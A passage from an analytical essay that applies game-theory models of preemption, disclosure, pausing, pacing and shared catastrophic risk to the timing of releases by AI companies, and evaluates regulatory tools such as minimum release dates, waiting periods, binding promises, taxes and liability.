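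If company 1 could see its rival's progress, it would release at date 2 only when the rival was far enough along to make waiting risky. If it can't, and believes there is a 60% chance that waiting is risky, it always releases at date 2, even in the 40% of cases when it could safely have waited. Revealing progress would delay the first release in those cases and would not speed it up in any others.

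### Committing to a date or reacting to rivals

Company 1 can at least see a release when it happens. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two firms that cannot react even when their rival adopts a new technology, because each commits to its own adoption date at the start.

Steg's adoption example, in which a firm with no fear of preemption would adopt in year 15, shows what observation changes:

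| | First adoption | Second adoption | Payoff of first firm | Payoff of second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms commit to dates | year 15 | year 26.5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Firms see and react | year 7.2 | year 26.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Suppose one firm has committed to adopting in year 15. If its rival adopted just before then, the first firm would still adopt on schedule, so the rival would have the market to itself for almost no time. The rival would earn 0.22, less than the 0.28 it gets by adopting in year 26.5. But if the first firm can react, it responds to being beaten by delaying its own adoption until year 26.5, which makes it worthwhile for the rival to adopt first. The race in Fudenberg and Tirole's model therefore comes from the firms' ability to change their plans.

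Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, shows that firms that commit adopt a new technology one after another, even if they are identical and however many there are.

AI companies can see launches and change their plans, so the second row is the better description. But a company can bring its release forward only if its model is ready. If the model is still months from completion, the company is in effect committed to a late date, and its rivals may not know this.

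### Does silence mean that a rival is behind?

Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, adds this kind of doubt to the two-firm adoption game. Each firm is either an innovator, which can adopt first, or an imitator, which can only follow, and knows only its own type. An innovator benefits if its rival takes it for an imitator, because the rival then sees less need to hurry. In equilibrium, innovators wait until a certain date and then adopt at random times, so the longer a firm waits, the more likely it seems to be an imitator.

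The same reasoning applies to the AI example in which the leader always gets 70% of its model's value and the release date is 0.38 when there is no doubt about rivals. Hendricks's equations then reduce to the rule that releases begin when the extra payoff from leading instead of following reaches a fraction q of its maximum, where q is now the probability that a rival cannot lead.

| Probability that the rival cannot lead | Earliest release | Quality of model | Payoff of a company that can lead |
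|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Doubt delays the first release and makes companies better off, but a small doubt has only a small effect here. Hendricks emphasises that small doubts can cause long delays. In a simplified version with straight-line payoffs, a 5% doubt postpones adoption by 55% of the time between the preemption date and the leader's ideal date. That figure assumes that as the first adoption is delayed, the follower's payoff rises 80% as fast as the leader's. If the follower's payoff doesn't rise at all, as in the AI example, the figure is only 5%.

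A company that refuses to release a model it considers unsafe counts as an imitator in this game. Rivals that learn such companies exist should therefore hurry less, provided they believe the refusal will last.

In Hendricks's model, a rival's silence is reassuring because a firm's ability never changes. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, reach the opposite conclusion for firms that keep improving in secret. Each of two firms makes improvements at random times and can end the race at any moment by patenting what it has. In equilibrium, a firm files for a patent once its innovation is worth more than a threshold, which falls over time. The longer the race lasts, the more progress a rival has probably made, and the more likely its next improvement is to make it file.

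The threshold for filing can fall steeply. Suppose that improvements come once a year on average, and that each adds an exponentially distributed amount, with a mean of 1, to an innovation's value. The discount rate is 20%, research costs nothing, and the loser gets nothing. A firm without a rival would file at a value of 5. According to the paper's formulas, a firm with a rival starts with a threshold of about 4.8, which falls towards 0.83 if the race goes on.

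Making progress public would shorten this race. The firms would then file no later than when their two innovations are together worth 1.67, twice the lowest threshold under secrecy. A firm that sees its rival getting close to filing wants to file first, so the rival wants to file earlier still. Under secrecy, neither knows how close the other is, which slows this process. But even under secrecy, if each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation, the firms file earlier than they would if they maximised their joint profit.

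Revealing progress slowed the release in the three-date example because a rival without a model could not release, so company 1 could safely wait once it knew the rival had none. Revealing progress speeds up filing in the patent race because even a firm that is far behind can file immediately, and it always prefers filing first to coming second. The other firm therefore cannot safely wait, even if it knows that this one is behind. An AI company that could launch a rough version at short notice is closer to a firm in the patent race, although its launch would not end the game for its rivals as a patent does.

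Rivals may also appear at unknown times. In Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), *Potential competition in preemption games*, each of two competitors becomes able to move at a secret random date, and neither knows the other is present until the other moves. Competitive pressure rises at some times and falls at others. Secrecy again tends to preserve some of the profits that preemption would destroy.

### Publishing failed tests

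Companies can also hide what they have learned about a danger they share. In Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), *Information disclosure in preemption races*, several firms consider the same risky project, which is either good for all of them or bad for all. Only the first to invest can earn anything. While a firm waits, it may learn from its tests that the project is bad and drop out. Its rivals learn of the failure only if it becomes public.

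When failures stay private, winning the race is a bad sign, because a rival may have found a fault and quietly given up. This form of the winner's curse makes each firm wait for more evidence from its own tests. If every failure is public, the absence of bad news counts as evidence from all the firms' tests, so they become confident sooner.

In the paper's numerical example, two firms each initially give the project a 50% chance of being good. Investing costs 0.7 and a good project pays 1, so investing breaks even once that chance reaches 70%. If the project is bad, each firm's tests reveal a failure at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. The first investment comes at time 0.53 if all failures are public, but no earlier than time 1.06 if none are.

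A published failure stops every firm, but a rule that failures will be published makes firms invest sooner if they have heard of none. With or without disclosure, competition pushes the firms to invest when the chance of a good project reaches 70%, so a bad project finds an investor 43% of the time. Disclosure only makes the failures and successes happen sooner. In this example, a society that loses more than 2.33 times as much from a failure as it gains from a success would prefer secrecy, because secrecy postpones an investment that is bad for society on average.

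A firm that discloses less than its rival learns from the rival's tests and reveals little about its own. This gives it an advantage in the race, so a company has a reason not to be the only one that publishes its failures.

These results depend on the assumption that tests can prove a project bad but not good. Bobtcheff and colleagues note that in a 2023 model by Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, where tests bring good news, making the news public can prolong experimentation.

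### Does knowing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

The oldest argument for secrecy in AI races concerns safety precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams' spending on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and its score is that capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

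Enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The paper's formulas give the following risks for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, this means a 70% risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. Armstrong and colleagues called the extra danger from public capabilities a curse of too much information. But in their model, as the last row shows, public capabilities could be safer than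 private knowledge when enmity was low and capability mattered little.

The idea that a tiny lead guarantees victory drives much of this result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a contest that involves luck. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they model safety choices, not release dates, but with two states as the players. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

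e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When two states are level and m is 1, giving up a tenth of full safety raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. When m is 6, it raises it to 65%.

When states learn their rivals' capabilities, those that discover a large gap compete less, while those that discover a small one cut their precautions to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, so public capability is then safer than private. In the main numerical example, private capability becomes safer once decisiveness rises above about 6. Safety is always at least as high when no state knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own, but a company that far along is unlikely to know so little about itself.

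Public knowledge of capabilities may not add much danger, even in a highly decisive race. In the extreme case where the higher score always wins, the formulas give a risk of about 49% with that example's parameters, whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. Soviet boasts about missile production helped convince the United States that it was far behind, and it built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed a small Soviet lead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. But the boasts and the satellite both date from October 1957, so their effects are hard to separate.

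Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably think a race is more decisive when they expect fast and predictable progress. If so, public knowledge of capabilities would become more dangerous as AI companies grew more certain of what their next training run would produce. The risk would be higher still if the loser could also cause a disaster, for instance by testing a rushed system, because each side would then get less of the benefit of its own precautions and take fewer of them.

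## Can companies that see each other's moves hold back together?

In the two-period game with safety tests, companies that chose at the same time could end up both releasing early or both waiting, and they earned more when both waited. Now suppose company 2 sees company 1's choice before making its own.

1. If company 1 has released, company 2 earns 0.26 by releasing and 0.216 by waiting, so it releases.
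2. If company 1 has waited, company 2 earns 0.304 by releasing and 0.36 by waiting, so it waits.
3. Company 1 can therefore expect 0.26 from releasing and 0.36 from waiting, and it waits.

Company 2 copies company 1, so company 1 effectively chooses for both, and the equilibrium in which both release early disappears. Once company 2 has waited, company 1 has no reason to switch to an early release, which would earn it 0.304 instead of 0.36.

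Observation does not help the companies hold back if company 2 would release whatever it saw. With a first-mover share of 95% instead of 80%, company 2 would do so, and company 1 would earn only 0.144 by waiting, so it would release too.

Seeing each other's moves helps companies hold back only if each responds to the others' waiting by waiting too. It can even start a race. In Steg's adoption example, a firm whose rival moved first gave way, which rewarded the rival for moving early.

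### Stopping development for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask why coordination is so hard.

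In this model, companies choose when to stop developing for good, not when to release. A company's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. It also creates a shared hazard, which depends only on the more advanced company's technology and disappears once both have stopped. A company that stops alone earns less and less while its rival continues, and the hazard remains.

If a company's rival has already stopped, another moment of development raises all the company's future profits by a small percentage but exposes them to a small chance of disaster. The company should stop once the chance of disaster per unit of time exceeds the percentage rate at which progress raises its profits.

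Suppose that progress raises a company's profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, and that the hazard after t years of development is 0.1t a year. The two rates are equal at t = 5. With a discount rate of 10%, stopping is always worth 10 times the company's current yearly profit. In year 4, continuing alone until year 5 is worth 10.5 times that profit, so the company continues. In year 5, continuing until year 6 is worth 9.5 times the current profit, so it stops.

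Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in every equilibrium, development ends between two bounds. The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop. The upper bound is where a company tied with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival's technology would not advance. In the paper's first version, they write that such a company always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop, so it overestimates the profit from continuing.

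In the example, both bounds are 5, because a rival's progress lowers a company's profit without changing the percentage the company gains from its own progress. The bounds differ if a strong rival makes progress more valuable. In one of the paper's examples, companies compete for market share, and a lead of one unit of technology wins 73% of the market. The bounds are then 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance of a disaster before development ends is 44% at the lower bound and 78% at the upper.

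The proof of the upper bound uses backward induction. With the bound at year 5, it runs as follows:

1. If one company has already stopped by year 5, the other gains nothing by going on alone, so it stops in year 5.
2. If both are still developing in year 5, either can stop and know that its rival will see this. By the first step, the rival stops at once. The danger ends, and both keep their profits.
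3. A company that went on instead could at best hope that its rival's technology stayed frozen. Even then it would earn less than by stopping, so no equilibrium goes past year 5.

A footnote extends the argument to any number of companies. But the hazard depends on the most advanced technology, so a single company that continues keeps everyone in danger. If one company stopped and each rival independently had a 95% chance of following, the chance that all of them stopped would be 95% with one rival and 81% with four.

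Companies that stop together may still stop late. In the worked example, the chance of a disaster before year 5 is 71%. If a rival's progress lowers a company's profit at a rate of 0.25 a year, the companies would maximise their joint profit by stopping after two and a half years, with a 27% chance of a disaster before then. In this model, seeing each other's moves prevents an endless race, but companies still have an incentive to get ahead before the race ends.

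### When news of a stop arrives late

The second step of the proof fails if the rival takes time to notice that a company has stopped. Until the rival notices, the company that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if the observation lag is long enough, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. Their numerical example keeps the profit rates of 0.5 and 0.25 and the discount rate of 10%, but sets the hazard at a constant 1 a year, so the companies would do best to stop immediately. Stopping together is worth 10 times a company's current yearly profit, compared with 1.2 times for racing forever and 0.7 times for stopping alone without the rival ever noticing.

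Endless racing is an equilibrium in this example only if companies take more than 15 years on average to learn of a rival's stop. A disaster takes one year on average, so with a 15-year lag the rival has only a 6% chance of learning of the stop before a disaster. Stopping together is so much better than racing that even this small chance makes it worth stopping first. At the lowest hazard that fits the example, just above 0.5 a year, the threshold is five years. Real companies would probably learn of a rival's stop much sooner, so a lag alone seems unlikely to cause an endless race when the danger is this great and each company trusts the other to respond.

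Shorter lags cause a milder problem. Each company would like to stop second, because whoever stops first falls behind until its rival notices. Both therefore keep developing for a while past the point where they would have stopped if they saw each other's moves instantly. When lags are short, this extra development shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

### When a rival may never stop

A company may also doubt that its rival would stop. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that each company is a "crazy type" that never stops. A rational company would also carry on if it thought the danger was negligible.

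With the same numbers and an average lag of two years, the model has three zones:

| Chance that a rival is willing to stop | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| below 9% | both companies always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | willing companies stop together at once, or everyone races |
| above 17% | willing companies can stop together at once, and a race between them is no longer certain in any equilibrium |

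In the top zone, the chance that two companies willing to stop will race forever falls quickly as trust rises. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, the chance that they race forever is at most 4%. Little trust is needed because disaster is so near in this example that racing is worth very little.

Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose the chance that a rival is willing to stop is about 8%:

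| Average lag | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| more than 2.3 years | willing companies stop together, or everyone races |
| 0.56 to 2.3 years | everyone races |
| less than 0.56 years | a race between willing companies is no longer certain |

Companies can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Stopping together requires each to act before it knows whether the other has stopped. When news is slow, a company that waits for confirmation takes a large risk in the meantime, so it may as well stop on the date. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so each company prefers to check first, and neither stops because both are waiting for the other. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still, because a willing rival will then follow almost at once.

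Even then, the guarantee is weak at such low trust. The proof shows only that the chance of willing companies racing forever is at most 90% when news takes half a year on average to arrive, and at most 30% when it arrives instantly.

In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes from the paper that a slowdown would need trust, transparency, and tools to verify what companies say about their development, as in nuclear arms control. The table supports this, but it also suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm if companies hardly trust each other.

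### Slowing down instead of stopping

Over the summer of 2026, public calls for restraint shifted from pausing AI development to slowing it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities must improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reports that two of Amodei's main competitors supported his call.

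Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to the September statements. The paper asks when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each of two companies can now choose any development speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full-speed development. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both companies face a shared hazard, which rises or stays the same as the more advanced company moves further beyond it.

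In the paper's pacing strategy, companies that are level advance together at speed g. If one is ahead, it slows down or pauses until the other catches up, provided safety knowledge is not too far behind. In the racing strategy, both always develop at full speed.

Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. By slowing down together from full speed to speed g, companies give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) each. A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Comparing these losses with the hazard gives three regions:

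- **Low hazard**, below (1 − g)(α − β): racing is an equilibrium, and companies that start level cannot pace forever.
- **Medium hazard**, between the two values: racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **High hazard**, above (1 − g)α: pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not.

The hazard here is an average that accounts for how the danger grows during a race. If this average is constant, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because both limits fall as g rises.

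In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.345. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and the leader starts racing again once the rival has caught up, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had never slowed down. So although both companies prefer pacing, neither gains by slowing down first unless the other slows down in response.

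The threat of a race can sustain such an agreement. If either company breaks the agreed pace, both race from then on. The threat is credible in the medium region because racing is also an equilibrium there. It does not work in the low region, where companies expect to earn more by racing than by pacing, even if the rest of society would prefer them to slow down.

This arrangement depends on companies seeing each other's progress, which the paper's deployment lag delays. A company can use the lag to race in secret and build up a lead that its rival cannot undo. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with a constant hazard whenever development gets ahead of safety knowledge:

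| Hazard | Without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | racing only | none |
| 0.6 | racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | racing or pacing | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | pacing only | any |

The example's numbers are illustrative, so the lags have no natural unit, but they differ widely. When the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short lag prevents pacing. With a lag, racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, although the paper tests this only with Nash equilibrium.

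A company that holds back a finished model makes it harder for everyone to slow development, because its rivals cannot see its progress. Prompt releases would help, as would independent evaluators inside the companies, which the paper suggests as a way to reveal progress before deployment. A delay between finishing a model and releasing it may do more harm in reality than in the paper, because a company can benefit from the model internally before release, as OpenAI seems to have done with Astra.

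### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

In both of these models, a greater danger makes companies more willing to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, reaches the opposite conclusion about deployment. In its two-player race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a successful deployment creates value V, of which the follower gets a share S. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The leader also pays a cost I. The average payoffs are

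leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. The survival threshold is the value above which the leader expects to gain anything at all:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

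Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system is safe with probability 80%, and deployment costs 8. The preemption threshold is 10 regardless of the size of the disaster, D, but the survival threshold is 35 if D is 100 and 260 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

At a value of 20 and with D at 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20, so leading is better than following. But the comparison leaves out the case where neither deploys and both get zero. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, on the grounds that the race is already under way. The model's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this assumption matters. Under deterrence, a side that holds back survives, and the threshold for a first strike rises with the cost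 of war. With the numbers above, that threshold would be 35, the same as the survival threshold.

The assumption can be tested by asking how likely a rival must be to deploy before a company should deploy too. Suppose that companies choose at the same time, that each rival deploys with the same probability, and that if several deploy, each of them is equally likely to be first and only the first pays the cost. At a value of 20, a company should deploy if the probability for each rival exceeds:

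| Loss to each company from a disaster | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 67% |

The size of the disaster affects companies' decisions to deploy unless a rival is certain to deploy. This casts doubt on Tan's prediction that smaller disasters would not slow the race, since a smaller disaster that raised companies' estimates of D could make them less willing to deploy. The deterrent weakens as the number of companies grows, because any one of them could cause the disaster. Tan states that the cancellation holds for any number of players, and the table suggests that the assumption behind it becomes more plausible as that number grows.

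Even two companies that see each other's past moves may be unable to wait if deployment will become profitable later. Suppose V rises by 4 at each date, reaching 36 at the last, while safety stays at 80% and D at 100. The third column gives the payoff if both wait now and then follow the equilibrium at the next date.

| Value | Deploy alone | Both wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.8 | 0 | both deploy |
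| 32 | −2.4 | −9.6 | both deploy |
| 28 | −5.6 | −11.2 | both deploy |
| 24 | −8.8 | −12.8 | both deploy |
| 20 | −12.0 | −14.4 | both deploy |
| 16 | −15.2 | −16.0 | both deploy |
| 12 | −18.4 | −17.6 | waiting is an equilibrium |

At the last date, a company gains 0.8 by deploying alone, so both try to deploy. Each expects this one date earlier and tries to deploy first, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier date back to the one where the value is 16. With smaller steps, the race would begin closer to Tan's threshold of 10. If the value stopped rising at 32, both companies could wait at every date and lose nothing. The cancellation therefore depends both on whether a rival will deploy now and on whether it will deploy eventually.

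Companies could coordinate in *Racing to Ruin* because stopping was permanent, so a company that stopped no longer threatened its rival. Waiting doesn't give a rival the same assurance, because a company that waits can still deploy later.

The table also leaves out the benefit of further safety research, because Tan's model has safety improve with time but compares leader and follower at a single moment. Suppose that waiting one more date raises safety from 80% to 81%, and that the rival will deploy at the next date. A company would then deploy first only at a value above about 17 if D is 100, and above about 40 if D is 1,000. Without the improvement, the threshold would be 14 in both cases. So a larger disaster does delay deployment if waiting makes disaster less likely.

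Differences in confidence can have the opposite effect. If a company thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, the preemption threshold falls from 10 to 3.75 when D is 100. Greater fear of disaster may make such a company hurry more. When D is 1,000, it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. Tan cites statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as examples of this reasoning.

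### Prisoners' dilemma or coordination problem?

Axios described the AI companies' position in July 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model from the research organisation RAND in which two countries choose at the same time between a baseline and an accelerated pace of development. In this model, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how large the shared danger is. The model does not cover companies or release dates.

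Exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence first. It gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with a probability x of less than one half. Both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A country that accelerates while the other does not gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If this is positive, the game is a prisoners' dilemma. If it is negative, both countries keeping to the baseline is an equilibrium, and so is both accelerating. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so that the dividing line is a cost of 20:

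| A country's average payoff | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the other accelerates | 30 | 10 |

Tan's cancellation appears in this table too. If its rival accelerates, a country gains 20 by accelerating as well, whether the shared cost is 10 or 30. If its rival keeps to the baseline, the country gains 10 by accelerating when the shared cost is 10 and loses 10 when it is 30. In both models, then, the best response to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate, but the models differ on whether the rival has to accelerate in the first place.

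Abraham and colleagues leave games with successive moves for later work, but their table is easy to solve that way. If the cost is 30, country 2 copies the choice it sees country 1 make, so country 1 keeps to the baseline and both earn 60. If the cost is 10, country 2 accelerates regardless of country 1's choice, and both accelerate. The result has the same form as in the two-period release game, where the loss from an early release plays a similar role to the shared cost here.

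In a repeated version of the game, restraint becomes harder to sustain as countries come to expect the technology soon. The technology arrives with some probability each round, and until then the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress. When the shared cost is 10 and each country must commit to one pace, staying at the baseline is an equilibrium only if it earns sufficiently higher interim returns than accelerating alone would. The difference must be at least 1.1 per round if the chance of arrival is 10% per round, and at least 10 if the chance is 50%.

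The chief executives' statements don't show whether AI companies are in a prisoners' dilemma or a coordination problem. In both games, every company earns more if all slow down than if all race, so a company could sincerely call for a general slowdown in either. But if its rivals did slow down, the company would race ahead in a prisoners' dilemma and keep to the slower pace in a coordination problem.

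## Which rules would change when companies release?

If AI companies are in a prisoners' dilemma, restraint has to come from a change to the game. A rule can remove a move, such as releasing before a certain date, from the game tree. It can also change the payoffs or what companies know when they choose.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* compares several rules in its example with a first-mover share of 70%, where one company releases at time 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Each model adds half its quality to society's welfare, minus the harm it does, and both are discounted. If the companies released together, welfare would be highest at time 2.64, when it would be 0.71. The preprint puts welfare without any rule at −0.59, but this assumes both companies release at 0.38. If one waits until 2.40, the same formula gives 0.06.

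### Minimum standards

If a rule bans releases before 2.64, neither company can undercut its rival by releasing earlier. Neither wants to wait longer, because after 2.40 a model loses more value through delay than it gains in quality. Both companies therefore release at 2.64, and each earns 0.36, more than the 0.21 it earns in the race.

The table shows what happens if the regulator picks a different date:

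| Earliest permitted release | Releases | Payoff of each company | Society's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rule | 0.38 and 2.40 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 and 2.40 | 0.26 and 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.65 | both at 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| 1.00 | both at 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 2.40 | both at 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 2.64 | both at 2.64 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 4.00 | both at 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The third row shows that a standard between about 0.61 and 0.74 leaves society worse off than no rule, although according to the preprint any standard between 0.38 and 2.64 is better than none. When the earliest release date is below about 0.61, a tie is worth less than following, so one company can lead while the other waits until 2.40 (unless they tie by accident). Above 0.61, a tie is worth more than following, and customers get two poor models at once.

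Setting the date too late reduces welfare much less than setting it too early. A standard at 4.00, which is 1.36 too late, reduces welfare by 0.05, while one that is 1.36 too early reduces it by 0.21. The regulator also doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm, because even if harm mattered ten times as much, the best date would only move to 3.29. Both results depend on the assumption that harm falls quickly and smoothly towards zero as a model improves. They would not hold for a fault that more development time doesn't fix.

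Real standards usually specify tests to pass, not release dates. If one company develops faster, it passes first and can take the 70% share, so the race would shift from release to development speed. The preprint also mentions two problems with the European Union's AI Act, which requires some AI systems to pass an assessment before they go on sale: the bodies writing the technical standards have repeatedly missed deadlines, and a company can still release earlier outside the EU.

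### Waiting periods

Another kind of rule makes a company announce that its model is finished and then wait to release it, perhaps while a regulator reviews it. The preprint claims that this backfires because companies will announce earlier by the full length of the wait, with worse models. This assumes that a company must freeze its model when it announces.

The preprint's own payoff formula does not support this. A company that announces at date a and then waits for a time Δ earns

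e^(−0.1(a + Δ)) × (quality at a) × (market share).

The wait multiplies the payoffs from leading and from following by the same factor, e^(−0.1Δ). The factor cancels when a company compares the two, so the first announcement stays at 0.38 and the release comes later. The proof in the appendix also cancels the factor, but then subtracts the wait from the resulting date without justification.

For a wait of 0.2, or about ten weeks if the unit is a year, the first release would be:

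| | Announcement | Release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preprint's claim | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Its formula, with the model frozen | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Its formula, if the model keeps improving | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

If models are frozen during the wait, the rule delays both companies' releases without changing the models. It is useful only if the review stops bad models or makes companies repair them. If companies can keep improving their models during the wait, they announce earlier and release on the same date as before. A wait longer than 0.38 would then work like a minimum release date, if companies could announce at the start.

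The claim would be true if something outside the game fixed the release date, such as a large customer's deadline. Companies would then have to freeze their models earlier by the full length of the wait. A weaker version holds if sales end on a fixed date because a new generation of models arrives. Suppose sales end at date 5, revenue is proportional to the time left, and there is no discounting. A wait of 1 takes a larger fraction of the follower's selling time than of the leader's, so leading becomes relatively more attractive, but the first announcement moves only from 0.28 to 0.25.

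### Binding promises

Companies might also restrict themselves. The preprint considers a stage before the race in which each company promises not to release before a certain date. If companies can break these promises freely, nothing changes. If the promises are binding, the preprint claims there is an equilibrium in which both companies promise to wait, for instance until 2.40.

It is not an equilibrium of the game as described for both companies to bind themselves to wait until 2.40. If one company does so, the other can stay free, release just before that date and earn 0.50, compared with only 0.36 if it makes the same promise.

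A single promise still stops a race between two companies. The other company no longer risks being preempted, so it waits until almost 2.40. The company that made the promise earns 0.21, the same as it would have earned in the race. If only one of three companies makes the promise, however, the other two still race each other, and the first release stays at 0.17. The first release is delayed only if all companies but one make the promise.

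Anthropic had a commitment of this kind until February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development or delay deployment if safety measures lagged behind capabilities. The preprint quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. In this model, his claim holds when at least two rivals are racing, but not when there is only one. A company could avoid the problem by making its promise conditional on all its rivals making the same one.

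### Taxes and liability

A tax on unsafe releases changes companies' payoffs but not the moves available to them. In the preprint, the tax equals the harm expected from a model of a given quality. It reduces the payoff from leading early much more than the payoff from following late, so the first release moves from 0.38 to 0.78 and the first model's quality rises from 0.32 to 0.54. The tax closes 54% of the welfare gap between the race and the best outcome, and the same percentage if one company leads and the other follows. It cannot close the rest because whoever releases first still gets 70% of the market.

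Liability makes a company pay only if its model turns out to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues work out the right amount for a company without rivals. A safe model earns the company 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C, while an unsafe one costs society D and the company L. If the risk is λ, a single period of sales is worthwhile for the company when 1 − λ exceeds λL, and for society when (1 − λ)(1 + C) exceeds λD. The two conditions are the same if

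L = D / (1 + C).

The company should therefore pay less than the full harm, because it receives only part of the benefit. If C is 1 and D is 4, the right liability is 2. The company would then accept a risk of up to 33%, the same limit as society. If it had to pay the full 4, it would refuse any risk above 20%.

The same formula aligns two companies' joint profit with society's interests, but it does not stop them from racing. In the earlier two-period example with perfect tests, liability was already 2, and both companies could still release early. With a first-mover share of 80%, the race disappears once liability exceeds 2.22. With a share of 95%, liability must exceed 2.58, which would make a company without rivals too cautious.

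Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the causes of the race instead. Public support for open-weight models would reduce the first-mover advantage, and wider access to computing power and data would encourage more varied research, so that models are less likely to share faults. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think regulators may have to prevent early releases directly.

A company held liable also cannot pay more than it owns. If the companies in the example had assets worth only 1, each would treat its liability as 1. An early release would then earn 0.2 on average in the first period, and both would release immediately.

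### Paying in advance and sharing the prize

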